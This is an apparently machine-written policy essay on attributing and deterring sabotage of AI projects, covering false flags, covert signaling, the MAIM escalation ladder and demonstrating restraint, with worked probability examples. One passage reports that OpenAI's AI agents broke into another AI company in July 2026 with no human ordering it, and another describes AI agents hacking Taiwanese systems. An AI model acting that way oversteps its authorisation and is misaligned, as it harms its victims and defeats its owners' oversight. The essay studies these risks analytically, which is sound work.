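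In this model, a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks. If blame cannot hurt the attacker, better evidence will not deter it. The victim would do better to reduce what an attacker can gain or to find a punishment that hurts. But a large gap between two countries' ability to trace attacks can be dangerous. A country that cannot identify its attackers is likely to be attacked, so it has little to lose and may attack first. Edwards and colleagues think peace would be more stable if both sides could trace attacks well.

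### False flags and third parties

The evidence discussed so far has been noisy but not faked. An attacker can also plant evidence against someone else. American officials say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The US National Security Agency reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East.

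North Korea and Iran were good countries to imitate because they already had reputations for aggressive hacking. In a version of Baliga and colleagues' model where one attacker can imitate others, that attacker prefers to imitate countries that attack often and are easy to detect and identify. When evidence points to such a country, that country usually is responsible, so the defender has less reason to suspect anybody else.

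China's reputation also makes it an obvious country to imitate. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, imagine a theft of secret fighter-jet plans that appears to come from China but could be someone else's work. Researchers faced the same doubt when they discovered GhostNet, a spying network that operated from China and reached computers around the world. They considered whether another state had run it from there to mislead them. This doubt also protects a country that others might imitate, because it can always claim that somebody framed it.

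Suppose investigators have proved that a run was sabotaged, and the trail leads to the rival's servers. If nobody plants evidence, they would expect to find such a trail in 80 percent of the rival's attacks and 10 percent of other attacks, so finding it raises the rival's chance of guilt from 60 to 92 percent. But if the other suspects plant it in half of their attacks, that chance rises only to about 69 percent. If they plant it in 80 percent, the trail barely changes the rival's chance of guilt.

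A third country could gain from framing one leading AI power for sabotaging the other, because the sabotage would delay the victim and the quarrel might distract both. A company behind in the race or a group that wants AI development to stop might see similar advantages. Edwards and colleagues show that a third party or an accident can break a peace that neither main power wanted to end. For this to happen, the victim has to be confident enough to blame the wrong country, and the accused country then has to find it worthwhile to attack in return.

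### When nobody gave the order

Investigators may trace an attack to a particular building without learning whether the government approved it. Edwards and colleagues point out that even an attack from a military facility may be a rogue operation. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, create a new version of this problem. When OpenAI's systems broke into another AI company in July 2026, investigators could eventually identify OpenAI as the source, but no person had ordered the break-in. If the victim had been a foreign government's laboratory, that government's leaders might have found it hard to believe that nobody ordered the attack.

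*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, treats attacks by AI agents on the infrastructure that runs them as a separate threat to plan for. Deterrence cannot work in the usual way on an agent that pursues its own goal without considering whether a foreign government will retaliate against its owner.

The victim can still threaten the owner. In 2008, after a smaller group in Gaza fired rockets, Israel warned that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory. Edwards and colleagues, writing in 2017, say that Hamas had usually restrained the group since then, as their model predicts. A similar warning might persuade governments and companies to supervise their AI agents more carefully, but only if supervision works well enough to prevent attacks. If it does not, carrying out the threat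 punishes the owner without making anybody safer.

The purpose of an act can be unclear even when the culprit is known. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, a study of cyber deterrence, argues that identifying an attacker is not enough, because cyber operations have several stages and purposes, as well as indirect effects. An intruder in a training cluster might be there to copy weights, to slow the run, or to keep both options open. A government that discovers the intruder early may not know which offense it is punishing.

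### How hard attribution really is

These models may understate the risk attackers face. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty, not a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technicians work out how an intrusion happened, other analysts build a profile of the attacker, and senior officials assess who was responsible and why. Confidence usually falls from the first step to the last, because analysts can learn from server records how an intruder got in but rarely why.

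Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". A company may not bother to investigate a break-in that seems harmless. As the damage increases, a government invests more people, money and political capital in finding the culprit, so attackers cannot assume they will get away with serious harm. Rid and Buchanan also argue that an attacker who wants to remain anonymous has to avoid mistakes, which reverses the familiar complaint that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

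Publishing the findings can produce more evidence. After the security company Kaspersky described a spying operation called Careto in 2014, the operators dismantled it within an hour. Other groups have taken weeks to shut theirs down, which may suggest a large bureaucracy had to approve the decision. Outside experts can also add analysis, as they did with Stuxnet.

Jon Lindsay reached a compatible conclusion in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), which Edwards and colleagues summarize as saying that deterrence works for high-value targets, while defense is a better investment for less valuable ones. Egloff adds in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant activity has been attributed. That record cannot include attacks that nobody noticed.

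Investigators work harder when they see more damage, and a leading AI laboratory is a high-value target. This is a serious objection to the idea that a saboteur could act with impunity. If a rival visibly wrecked a training run, or stole weights and then used them, the victim's government would probably devote a huge effort to finding out who did it. The objection is weaker for a stall that looks like a hardware fault, because investigators would first have to recognize that somebody caused it.

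Even a correct attribution may not convince others. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outside experts were skeptical until the FBI released more evidence. A government that relies on a secret source might be certain of a rival's guilt and still be unable to persuade its allies.

### What AI does to attribution

AI agents can now do much of an attacker's work. In July 2026, up to eight of them spent four days breaking into Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, according to Lee (2026), in *Dark models*. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the operation, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source. (As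 in the blame game, a government may have a suspect it prefers not to name.)

Lee argues that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies that make them, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately also avoids the record of every request that using a model on its maker's servers may leave. Investigators may learn less from the style of malicious code if many groups use the same model to write it.

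More capable AI could also add suspects. Investigators sometimes reason that only a state could have carried out a very sophisticated attack, but this inference is weaker if AI agents let small groups do the same. In the stalled-run example, suppose the main rival's share of the suspicion fell from 60 to 40 percent. Even with proof of sabotage, retaliating against the rival would then lose 5 on average, instead of breaking even.

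But AI can also help investigators. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as labor-intensive work for teams with many specialties, and AI systems can do some of that work. Gekker and colleagues expect AI to help defenders review code and spot unusual activity on a scale that human analysts could not manage alone. Judging by Baliga and colleagues' Iranian example, though, deterrence may not improve if such tools find more attacks without revealing who is behind them.

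Governments can still trace large operations that people built without AI agents. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a Chinese hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY. Lee reports that the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. The group had been active since May 2018, about eight years before the seizure.

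Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considered 66 arguments about cyber conflict, including that attacks are hard to attribute quickly or exactly. He concluded that AI would help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and that no single answer covers the whole field. The Taiwanese and QTFY cases fit that conclusion, but two cases are too few to show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

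### A declared American policy

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI among the top ten priorities in AI security. The United States has not said how it would respond if another state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure, and private companies own most of what such a state would target. Gekker and colleagues worry that adversaries may therefore think the risk acceptable.

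They propose a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, and would vary with the seriousness of the attack. They think the US government usually identifies who is behind major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove this in public. The policy would therefore have to cover what the government does when it is convinced a country is guilty and that country denies it.

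Baliga and colleagues' work supports the general idea of deciding in advance, but it also shows a problem with keeping the details secret. A classified rule can make officials more consistent, but it deters only adversaries who know or correctly guess what it contains. The public statement could at least say that the United States will respond firmly when its evidence is strong. Promising to punish every suspicious failure would commit the country to many mistakes.

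Gekker and colleagues want the government to have a range of mild responses so that it can avoid escalation, but Baliga and colleagues show that having a mild option can weaken deterrence. If retaliation might lead to war, there is a strong case for keeping some mild options, even if they weaken deterrence somewhat.

Gekker and colleagues see another problem with making any declaration. If the government names particular AI systems as strategic assets, it might reveal to its adversaries which ones are most valuable and how worried it is about protecting them.

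## Whether a hidden act can send a message

A government may be able to warn its rivals through an act it never admits, as well as by publishing a policy. President Nixon hid the bombing of Cambodia from the American public, but the North Vietnamese troops being bombed almost certainly noticed. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, cite the bombing as a case suggesting that leaders use covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. Most earlier research had assumed that secrecy was an alternative to signaling.

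If they are right, a deniable act in an AI crisis might also get a message across, provided that the rival's government notices it.

### Hidden from the public, visible to the rival

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that a covert operation tends to be visible to the local allies it helps and the adversary it hurts. When a rebel army receives anti-aircraft missiles, the rebels usually know who sent them, and the pilots they fire at soon learn that the rebels have an outside supplier.

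The adversary also needs a reason to take the operation seriously. According to Carson and Yarhi-Milo, the sponsor has spent resources it cannot recover, risked escalation by the adversary, and exposed its leaders to political risk at home. They studied Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, using recently declassified records, and found that adversaries and local partners both noticed covert military aid and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve.

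A leader who runs a covert operation risks political punishment for starting it if the secret gets out, whereas Fearon's audience costs come from backing down. A rival that detects the operation can see that the leader took this risk, even though the leader can still stop without embarrassment.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the argument persuasive overall but pointed out that covert action seems to involve less of each cost and risk than open action, so a rival might read it as weakness. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In most cases, American leaders ruled out an invasion because the stakes were too low to justify one. In Guatemala in 1954, for example, officials knew an invasion was more likely to succeed but still chose the covert option.

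Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that observers consider what else the leader could have done. If open intervention was not an option, observers compare the covert operation with diplomacy or doing nothing, so it looks bold. This seems reasonable for AI sabotage, since few people expect a government to bomb a rival's data center in peacetime. But O'Rourke also asks how a rival would know that an operation is a message, when governments have many other reasons to act secretly. One obvious reason to sabotage a rival's training run is to gain time.

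### Soviet pilots over Korea

Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) describes hidden acts that both sides understood and neither discussed. John Schuessler summarizes one such case, from the Korean War, in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a collection of reviews introduced by Goddard (2020). The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly combat missions and operate air defenses. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to spring 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 aircraft. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government deliberately kept their involvement secret.

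Carson thinks both governments wanted to keep the war limited. An open Soviet intervention could have strengthened Americans who wanted a wider war. By hiding its role, the Soviet Union showed that it meant to stay within limits, and by staying silent, the United States showed that it would accept them. So the Americans could learn from the covert use of Soviet pilots that Moscow was willing to fight but did not want a larger war.

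China's secret entry into the Korean War deterred nobody because its army hid from the forces it was about to attack. The Soviet pilots in that war, by contrast, met their opponents daily and hid mainly from the public.

Schuessler reports that Carson's theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book's case studies. Lawfare notes that the cases run from the Spanish Civil War to Iran's arming of Shiite militias in Iraq. But another reviewer, Dan Reiter, warns that states that want secrecy often conceal or destroy the records afterwards. Historians can study a hidden act only if evidence of it survives, so the known cases may make rivals seem better at noticing one another's secrets than they are.

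It is also unclear how much a denial calms the public once a hidden act is exposed. *Denying the Obvious* compares how people in the target country react to overt attacks and to attacks that the attacker denies. It found that denials had a significant effect, but an earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon did not.

Sabotage of an AI project would be harder to handle as an open secret. It could be mistaken for a technical fault, whereas a pilot under fire from another jet knows he is being attacked. American military intelligence also learned of the Soviet pilots directly, so the government could decide who else would know. At an AI company, engineers would notice the sabotage first, and they might tell investors or reporters, or fix the problem without telling anyone. The government might find out too late to keep the secret, or might never find out.

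### Claiming an act after the fact

A saboteur who wants the rival to understand the message can claim the act, either in public or privately to the rival's leaders. Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski call this voluntary attribution in their work on cyber operations. A private claim gives the leaders the information they need to respond to a demand and lets them give way without the public knowing.

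A public claim commits the sender more firmly. Before the 2020 election, US officials told reporters that they were developing information-warfare tactics against Russia's senior leaders and elites. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) calls such declarations tying-hands signals, because the administration could not easily back away from them without losing credibility at home and abroad.

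Either kind of claim may use up the capability behind it. Brendan Green and Austin Long have studied how states decide whether to reveal secret military capabilities. A state gains politically when its rival learns of a capability, but may lose the military advantage once the rival prepares a defense. That loss is a serious problem for network intrusions, because a company that learns how an intruder got in can often fix the weakness.

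### The MAIM ladder

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on the sabotage of AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. The theory concerns superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect a state that fears a rival's bid for AI dominance to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none should dare to make such a bid.

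The threatened responses form a ladder, from spying through covert sabotage to open attacks. In a later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the steps should communicate rising discomfort and show a willingness to go further. What a target could actually learn differs a great deal from one step to the next:

| Step | What the target would probably notice | What it could conclude |
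|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Nothing, or an intruder in its network | A rival is watching the project or stealing from it |
| Covert sabotage | A stalled run or a disappointing model | Little, unless investigators find tampering |
| Open cyberattack | Computers or their power supply suddenly failing | Somebody wants the project stopped and doesn't mind if this is obvious |
| Physical attack on data centers | Explosions | The attacker will risk war to stop the project |
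| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | The attacker considers the project worth a war |

Covert sabotage is the first step on the escalation ladder that does real damage, but the target may learn very little from it. Hendrycks and colleagues want a state's readiness to disable rival AI projects to be common knowledge, but they also note that training runs are unpredictable enough to give a saboteur cover. A state could try to make its readiness known and still keep that cover by declaring that it will sabotage certain projects, then never admitting to any particular case.

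In the stalled-run example, if a declaration persuaded the victim that saboteurs attack 10 percent of large runs rather than 2 percent, the victim's estimate of the chance that a stall was sabotage would rise from 8 to 33 percent. The declaration would make sabotage easier to recognize, but two in three stalls would still have innocent causes, and the victim would probably blame the rival for some of those too.

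### Can a rival see what it is supposed to stop?

A state has to find a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks this is MAIM's critical weakness. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread over too many laboratories for them to follow. The spying could itself cause a crisis, because the same intrusion can be used to monitor a project or steal from it.

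Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, and ordering sabotage. Even if China traced the sabotage to the United States, it would have trouble working out which of its actions had provoked the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would at least encourage states to let one another inspect their projects. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but states would be more likely to act on their mistakes under it. The theory therefore depends heavily on inspections that states have yet to agree to.

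*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out a circular problem. (The institute favors halting advanced AI development by international agreement.) States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary spying and sabotage and to develop into a system of verification. That could solve the problem, but the early period would be the most dangerous, because the threats would be in force before inspections began.

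### Where the line is

MIRI's main complaint is about red lines, the thresholds that a rival must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. MIRI argues that this is dangerously late and that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to stop. A company could also approach the line gradually, with AI doing slightly more of its research each month, so that a rival never has a clear moment to object. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because AI models tend to improve in many areas at once. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

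In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with one. If other communication fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

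The power grid is an easy case for sending a message, because everyone would notice an outage. Early escalation against an AI project would more likely be covert sabotage, and a target that blamed a stall on bad chips would not learn that it had crossed a line.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney draw the opposite conclusion from the same nuclear warning. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China might therefore hesitate to sabotage an American project at all. If the warning is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, it should also discourage the open cyberattacks on Hendrycks and Khoja's own escalation ladder. A cautious saboteur would then stick to covert sabotage, where the message is easiest to miss.

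### Whether MAIM needs attribution

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, its origin is clear, and the victim can be confident of hitting back, but all three may be untrue of AI sabotage. They also doubt that governments will come to see a large training run as an act of war, when most people now see it as normal business and would see a missile strike on a data center as outrageous.

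Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change once officials understand the danger. They also say the comparison with MAD is misleading on attribution. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state acts first to stop a project it fears, and the risk of sabotage can deter a rival whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage.

Sabotage can deter a project even if the owner doesn't know who the saboteurs are. Suppose a project costs 50, would be worth 100 if it succeeds, and has an 80 percent chance of success. On average, it gains its owner 30. If the owner expects saboteurs to wreck half of all such projects, the chance of success falls to 40 percent and the project loses 10 on average, so the owner has reason to give it up.

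But MAIM is supposed to steer states toward safer projects as well as make AI development less rewarding. Steering works only if a project's owner believes that the risk of sabotage depends on what it does. If a cautious project is as likely to fail as a recursion, the threat gives the owner no reason to choose the cautious one. The owner would not learn from a series of unexplained stalls that its choice of project matters, and it might respond just by buying more reliable chips.

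The same problem affects the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a step-by-step account of the theory from an AI policy think tank, includes the premise that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. A government cannot back down to avoid a war if it thinks it has only had a run of technical faults.

### Damage without a halt

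MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival even if the message were clear, since developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage causes only delay, a state that believes superintelligence would decide its survival will carry on.

The same essay reports that in two AI crisis games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. The result fits the idea that covert sabotage can become an ongoing hindrance that a player tolerates and does not treat as a demand.

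Hendrycks and Khoja think that MAIM would still be useful against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving it less for research. If it ignored each step and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions. If the rival never identifies a saboteur, the argument about spending still holds, but the argument about intentions fails because a government that doesn't respond when its project stalls may not have understood why it stalled.

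### The price of being understood

In the stalled-run example, a government that sees only a stall puts the chance that its main rival caused it at about 5 percent (0.08 × 0.6). If the rival did cause it, the rival has gained time but told the government almost nothing. To make a demand, the rival would have to claim the sabotage and lose its deniability, and perhaps its access to the network.

Suppose a saboteur has delayed a run by three months and can still get into the victim's systems. If it stays silent, it has a 70 percent chance of causing another three-month delay later, for an average of 2.1 months. If it publicly claims the sabotage and demands restraint, the victim finds and closes the way in. The victim also has a 20 percent chance of retaliating, which the saboteur considers as bad as losing five months. The saboteur values restraint as much as a twelve-month delay. Claiming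 the act is therefore better than staying silent only if the victim is more than about 26 percent likely to agree.

A private claim could be less risky, because leaders who have not been publicly humiliated have less need to retaliate. If the chance of retaliation fell to 5 percent, the saboteur would need only about a 20 percent chance of agreement. That would drop to about 2.5 percent if the saboteur also had a second, equally good way in that the claim would not expose and that it could use if the victim refused. Some messages are therefore worth sending for a state with many ways into a rival's systems but not for a state with only one.

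The saboteur also has to prove its claim, since anyone can take credit for a stall. Describing how it got in would be convincing but would show the victim what to repair. It could instead deposit a sealed prediction with a neutral government beforehand, naming the run and the week in which it would stall. Opening the prediction afterwards would show that the saboteur had known about the stall in advance, without explaining how it was done. (It would not quite prove authorship, because a spy who had discovered somebody else's plan could make the same prediction.)

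Silent sabotage can still make a victim more cautious without sending a message. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon considers armies whose networks may contain hidden intruders. When something fails, commanders cannot tell whether an enemy or their own mistake caused it. Fearon suggests that if both sides have this doubt, it could be a mild force for peace, because each would have less confidence in any complicated attack. But a saboteur cannot use this caution to demand a particular concession, because it extends to everything that depends on the victim's computers.

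In another chapter, Karl Mueller observes that attacks subtle enough to hide are hard to deter with threats but may also achieve less. He advises states not to try secret attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation. A state that is caught still sends a message, but it can't choose the wording or timing.

### Mutual sabotage or riding it out

Sabotage may be attractive even to a state with no message to send. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, starting with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other.

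Suppose, for example, that each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Each country gains 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 1 each instead of 3.

In such a game, a country that discovers sabotage learns nothing about its rival's resolve, because any kind of rival would have committed it. Sabotage can carry a message only if the rival sometimes has the chance to commit it and chooses not to.

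Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In many games, repetition helps players cooperate because they can punish a cheat later, but punishment is difficult when a player cannot tell whether anybody cheated. Root does find, however, that including shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or AI that its developers cannot control, could create conditions for cooperation.

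*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to discourage attacks and avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also puts resilience first and combines it with mutual promises not to attack AI projects, though making such promises believable is a separate problem. He considers the threat behind MAIM implausible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM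 keeps both sides permanently ready to strike first.

The disagreement affects how states should build data centers. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage can't deter a project that nobody can sabotage. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want more protection. A company that can recover from sabotage in a day loses little, so the saboteur gains little time and has little to bargain with. The company's government also has less reason to retaliate before investigators finish. That would be a clear advantage in a crisis that began with an unexplained stall, whatever MAIM's merits as a deterrent.

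Root's result also gives some support to resilience. If sabotage gained a country nothing, it would no longer be the best choice against every move the rival could make. But resilience can do little about theft, which leaves the victim's project running and may still help the thief catch up.

### When damage carries a message

A hidden act works as a signal only if the rival's leaders learn that it was deliberate, know who was responsible and can connect it with something they could stop doing. The Soviet pilots in Korea met these conditions without any statement from Moscow because American leaders could see the aircraft, the front line and the war. A stalled AI training run meets none of these conditions on its own, but it could meet all of them if a private message soon followed with a demand and convincing proof that the sender had caused the stall.

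Poisoned training data is a poor way to send a message, even if the victim finds it and traces it to the attacker. The attacker needed it to stay hidden, so the victim will probably infer that the attacker hoped to do more harm rather than to communicate. Stealing model weights also conveys little, because the victim learns only that a rival wanted its model.

Tampering with the answers given to distillers, which the American agencies publicly advised in September 2026, may be the best current example of a hidden act that can deter. A Chinese company that distills an American model may never know which answers were false, but it has read the advice and knows it would have to stop distilling to avoid them.

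## Showing restraint when a halt is hard to see

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the rival expects that holding back will make the sabotage stop. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits Schelling with the point that deterrence needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. In a Cold War crisis, a government could back up such a promise by withdrawing forces that the other side was watching.

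### Pulling back in plain sight

Nation (1989), in *The utility of de-escalatory confidence-building measures*, weighed the political and military drawbacks of steps either superpower might take to calm a crisis. Four seemed workable: bringing civilian leaders back from emergency locations, ending civil defense measures, returning bombers to their main bases in phases, and no longer interfering with communications or with the satellites and other technical means each side used to check on the other. In 1962, McNamara had expected the Russians to notice immediately if the United States relaxed its bomber alert.

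In the spring of 1986, RAND played two games to find out whether agreed rules about military openness, such as giving advance notice of large exercises and inviting foreign observers to watch them, would help in a US-Soviet crisis. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) reports the results. Governments were negotiating over such measures in Stockholm at the time, and NATO had presented a package of six there in January 1984 (Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues, *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, 1986).

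Kahan and colleagues asked whether the measures help leaders make crucial distinctions and decisions, make no difference, or do more harm than good. The second hypothesis came closest to fitting the results. The games provided no evidence that the measures could reduce miscalculation or misunderstanding, but the measures did not appear to make misunderstandings worse. The players tended to concentrate on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions.

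Two games are too few to settle the question, but the finding is discouraging. Telling a player in advance that an exercise will end on Friday helps only if the player has not already decided what the exercise is for.

Kahan and colleagues also wanted more research on how intimidation and surprise affect each other. Advance notice makes a surprise attack harder, but an announced exercise can still frighten a neighbor. Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, point out that the Soviet Union used exercises to pressure Poland in 1980–81 and as cover for massing its forces before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

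The rules left gaps too. From 1975, governments had to announce exercises of 25,000 troops or more, and the Stockholm agreement of September 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000. A Warsaw Pact division had between 11,500 and 12,500 troops, so it could exercise unannounced. Twice a year the Soviet Union also rotated about 125,000 conscripts into Eastern Europe without having to announce it, and Western governments sometimes found it hard to tell quickly whether the outgoing troops had left. Foreign observers depended on what their hosts chose to show them. In the fall of 1988, when Soviet leaders were advertising a new defensive doctrine, Western observers saw almost no defensive maneuvers.

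Both alliances also misread exercises they could see. Beatrice Heuser writes that in the early 1980s the West thought its exercises were transparently defensive, while the East saw them as possible cover for a surprise attack. One command post exercise led to a Soviet nuclear alert. *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, Blackwell's study of nuclear signaling through exercises, found that the other side rarely received the intended message.

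### What an idle data center means

When a government or company pauses an AI training run, the pause is harder to see than an army's withdrawal. A rival may not notice it. A rival that does notice has to work out whether the owner stopped on purpose, something broke, or the work moved to another site.

Suppose a rival's satellites show that a large data center has suddenly gone cold. The rival's analysts think that out of 30 such cases, 5 would be voluntary pauses, 15 would be breakdowns, and 10 would be cases where the owner had moved the work elsewhere. They would therefore put the chance of a voluntary pause at about 17 percent.

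An announcement helps, but less than the owner might hope. Suppose owners announce every real pause, but also falsely claim a pause for a fifth of breakdowns and for half of the cases where they move the work. The rival would hear 13 announcements, of which 5 (38 percent) would be true.

The owner can do better by announcing the date a week ahead, since breakdowns cannot be scheduled. That leaves 5 true announcements and 5 false ones, in which the work has moved to another site. Only a search of other sites can address that suspicion. If inspectors would find the moved work four times in five, a search that finds nothing raises the chance of a real pause from 50 percent to 83 percent, or 5 in 6.

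The rival also needs to know why the owner paused. A company might stop for a month to improve its methods and then go faster than before, and that kind of halt shows no goodwill even if it is visible.

### Ending sabotage that nobody admitted

Suppose a government has been secretly sabotaging a rival's training runs and decides to stop. It never admitted to the sabotage, so it has no declared campaign to end, and some of the rival's runs will still fail for ordinary reasons.

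In the stalled-run example, saboteurs attacked 2 percent of large runs, and 21.4 percent of all runs stalled. If the saboteurs stopped, 20 percent would still stall, a change too small for any victim to detect. Even if they had been attacking 10 percent of runs, a halt would lower the share that stalled only from 27 to 20 percent. A country with 50 large runs a year would then expect 10 stalls instead of 13 or 14, but even if the sabotage continued, it would have about a one in six chance of seeing 10 or fewer.

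The saboteur could privately hand over a list of the systems it had broken into. Like a private claim of sabotage, the list would be convincing but would end the saboteur's access. Even then, the victim could not be sure that the list was complete.

US law offers another, weaker form of reassurance. Patell and Guest note that the president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members, or can skip advance notice and explain why later. They suggest that Congress could tighten these exceptions to make American restraint more believable. A foreign government could read the new law, but it would have to trust that officials were obeying it because it could not attend the briefings.

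### Promising not to use an advantage

Most of *Demonstrating Restraint* concerns a state that does not pause. Patell, of the AI research organization GovAI, and Guest, of IAPS, imagine that the United States develops powerful AI well before its rivals. Those rivals fear that this will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely, and they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believes in it may attack anyway.

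By restraint, Patell and Guest mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival even if AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". A promise of restraint runs into two problems that ordinary promises between states mostly avoid:

- **Power shift.** The United States makes the promise while other countries can still punish it, but would have to keep the promise when perhaps nobody could. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.
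- **Type shift.** Signaling models usually assume that a state is either aggressive or not, and stays that way. Real governments change their leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when they gain great power.

### Who pays, and when

Patell and Guest use Quek's four kinds of cost and reverse Fearon's analysis, so that the sender is trying to prove it will hold back rather than fight.

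An invented example shows why the kind of cost matters. Suppose the leading state gains 60 if its rival leaves it alone and it develops AI peacefully. An aggressive state would gain 100 by trampling the rival, while a restrained state has no wish to. If the rival attacks first, the leading state gets nothing. The rival will attack unless the leading state sends a signal it believes. Each signal has a cost of 50:

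| Kind of signal | When the state pays 50 | Payoff if it keeps its promise | Payoff if an aggressive state breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | 60 | 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | 10 | 50 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 10 | 50 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | 60 | 50 |

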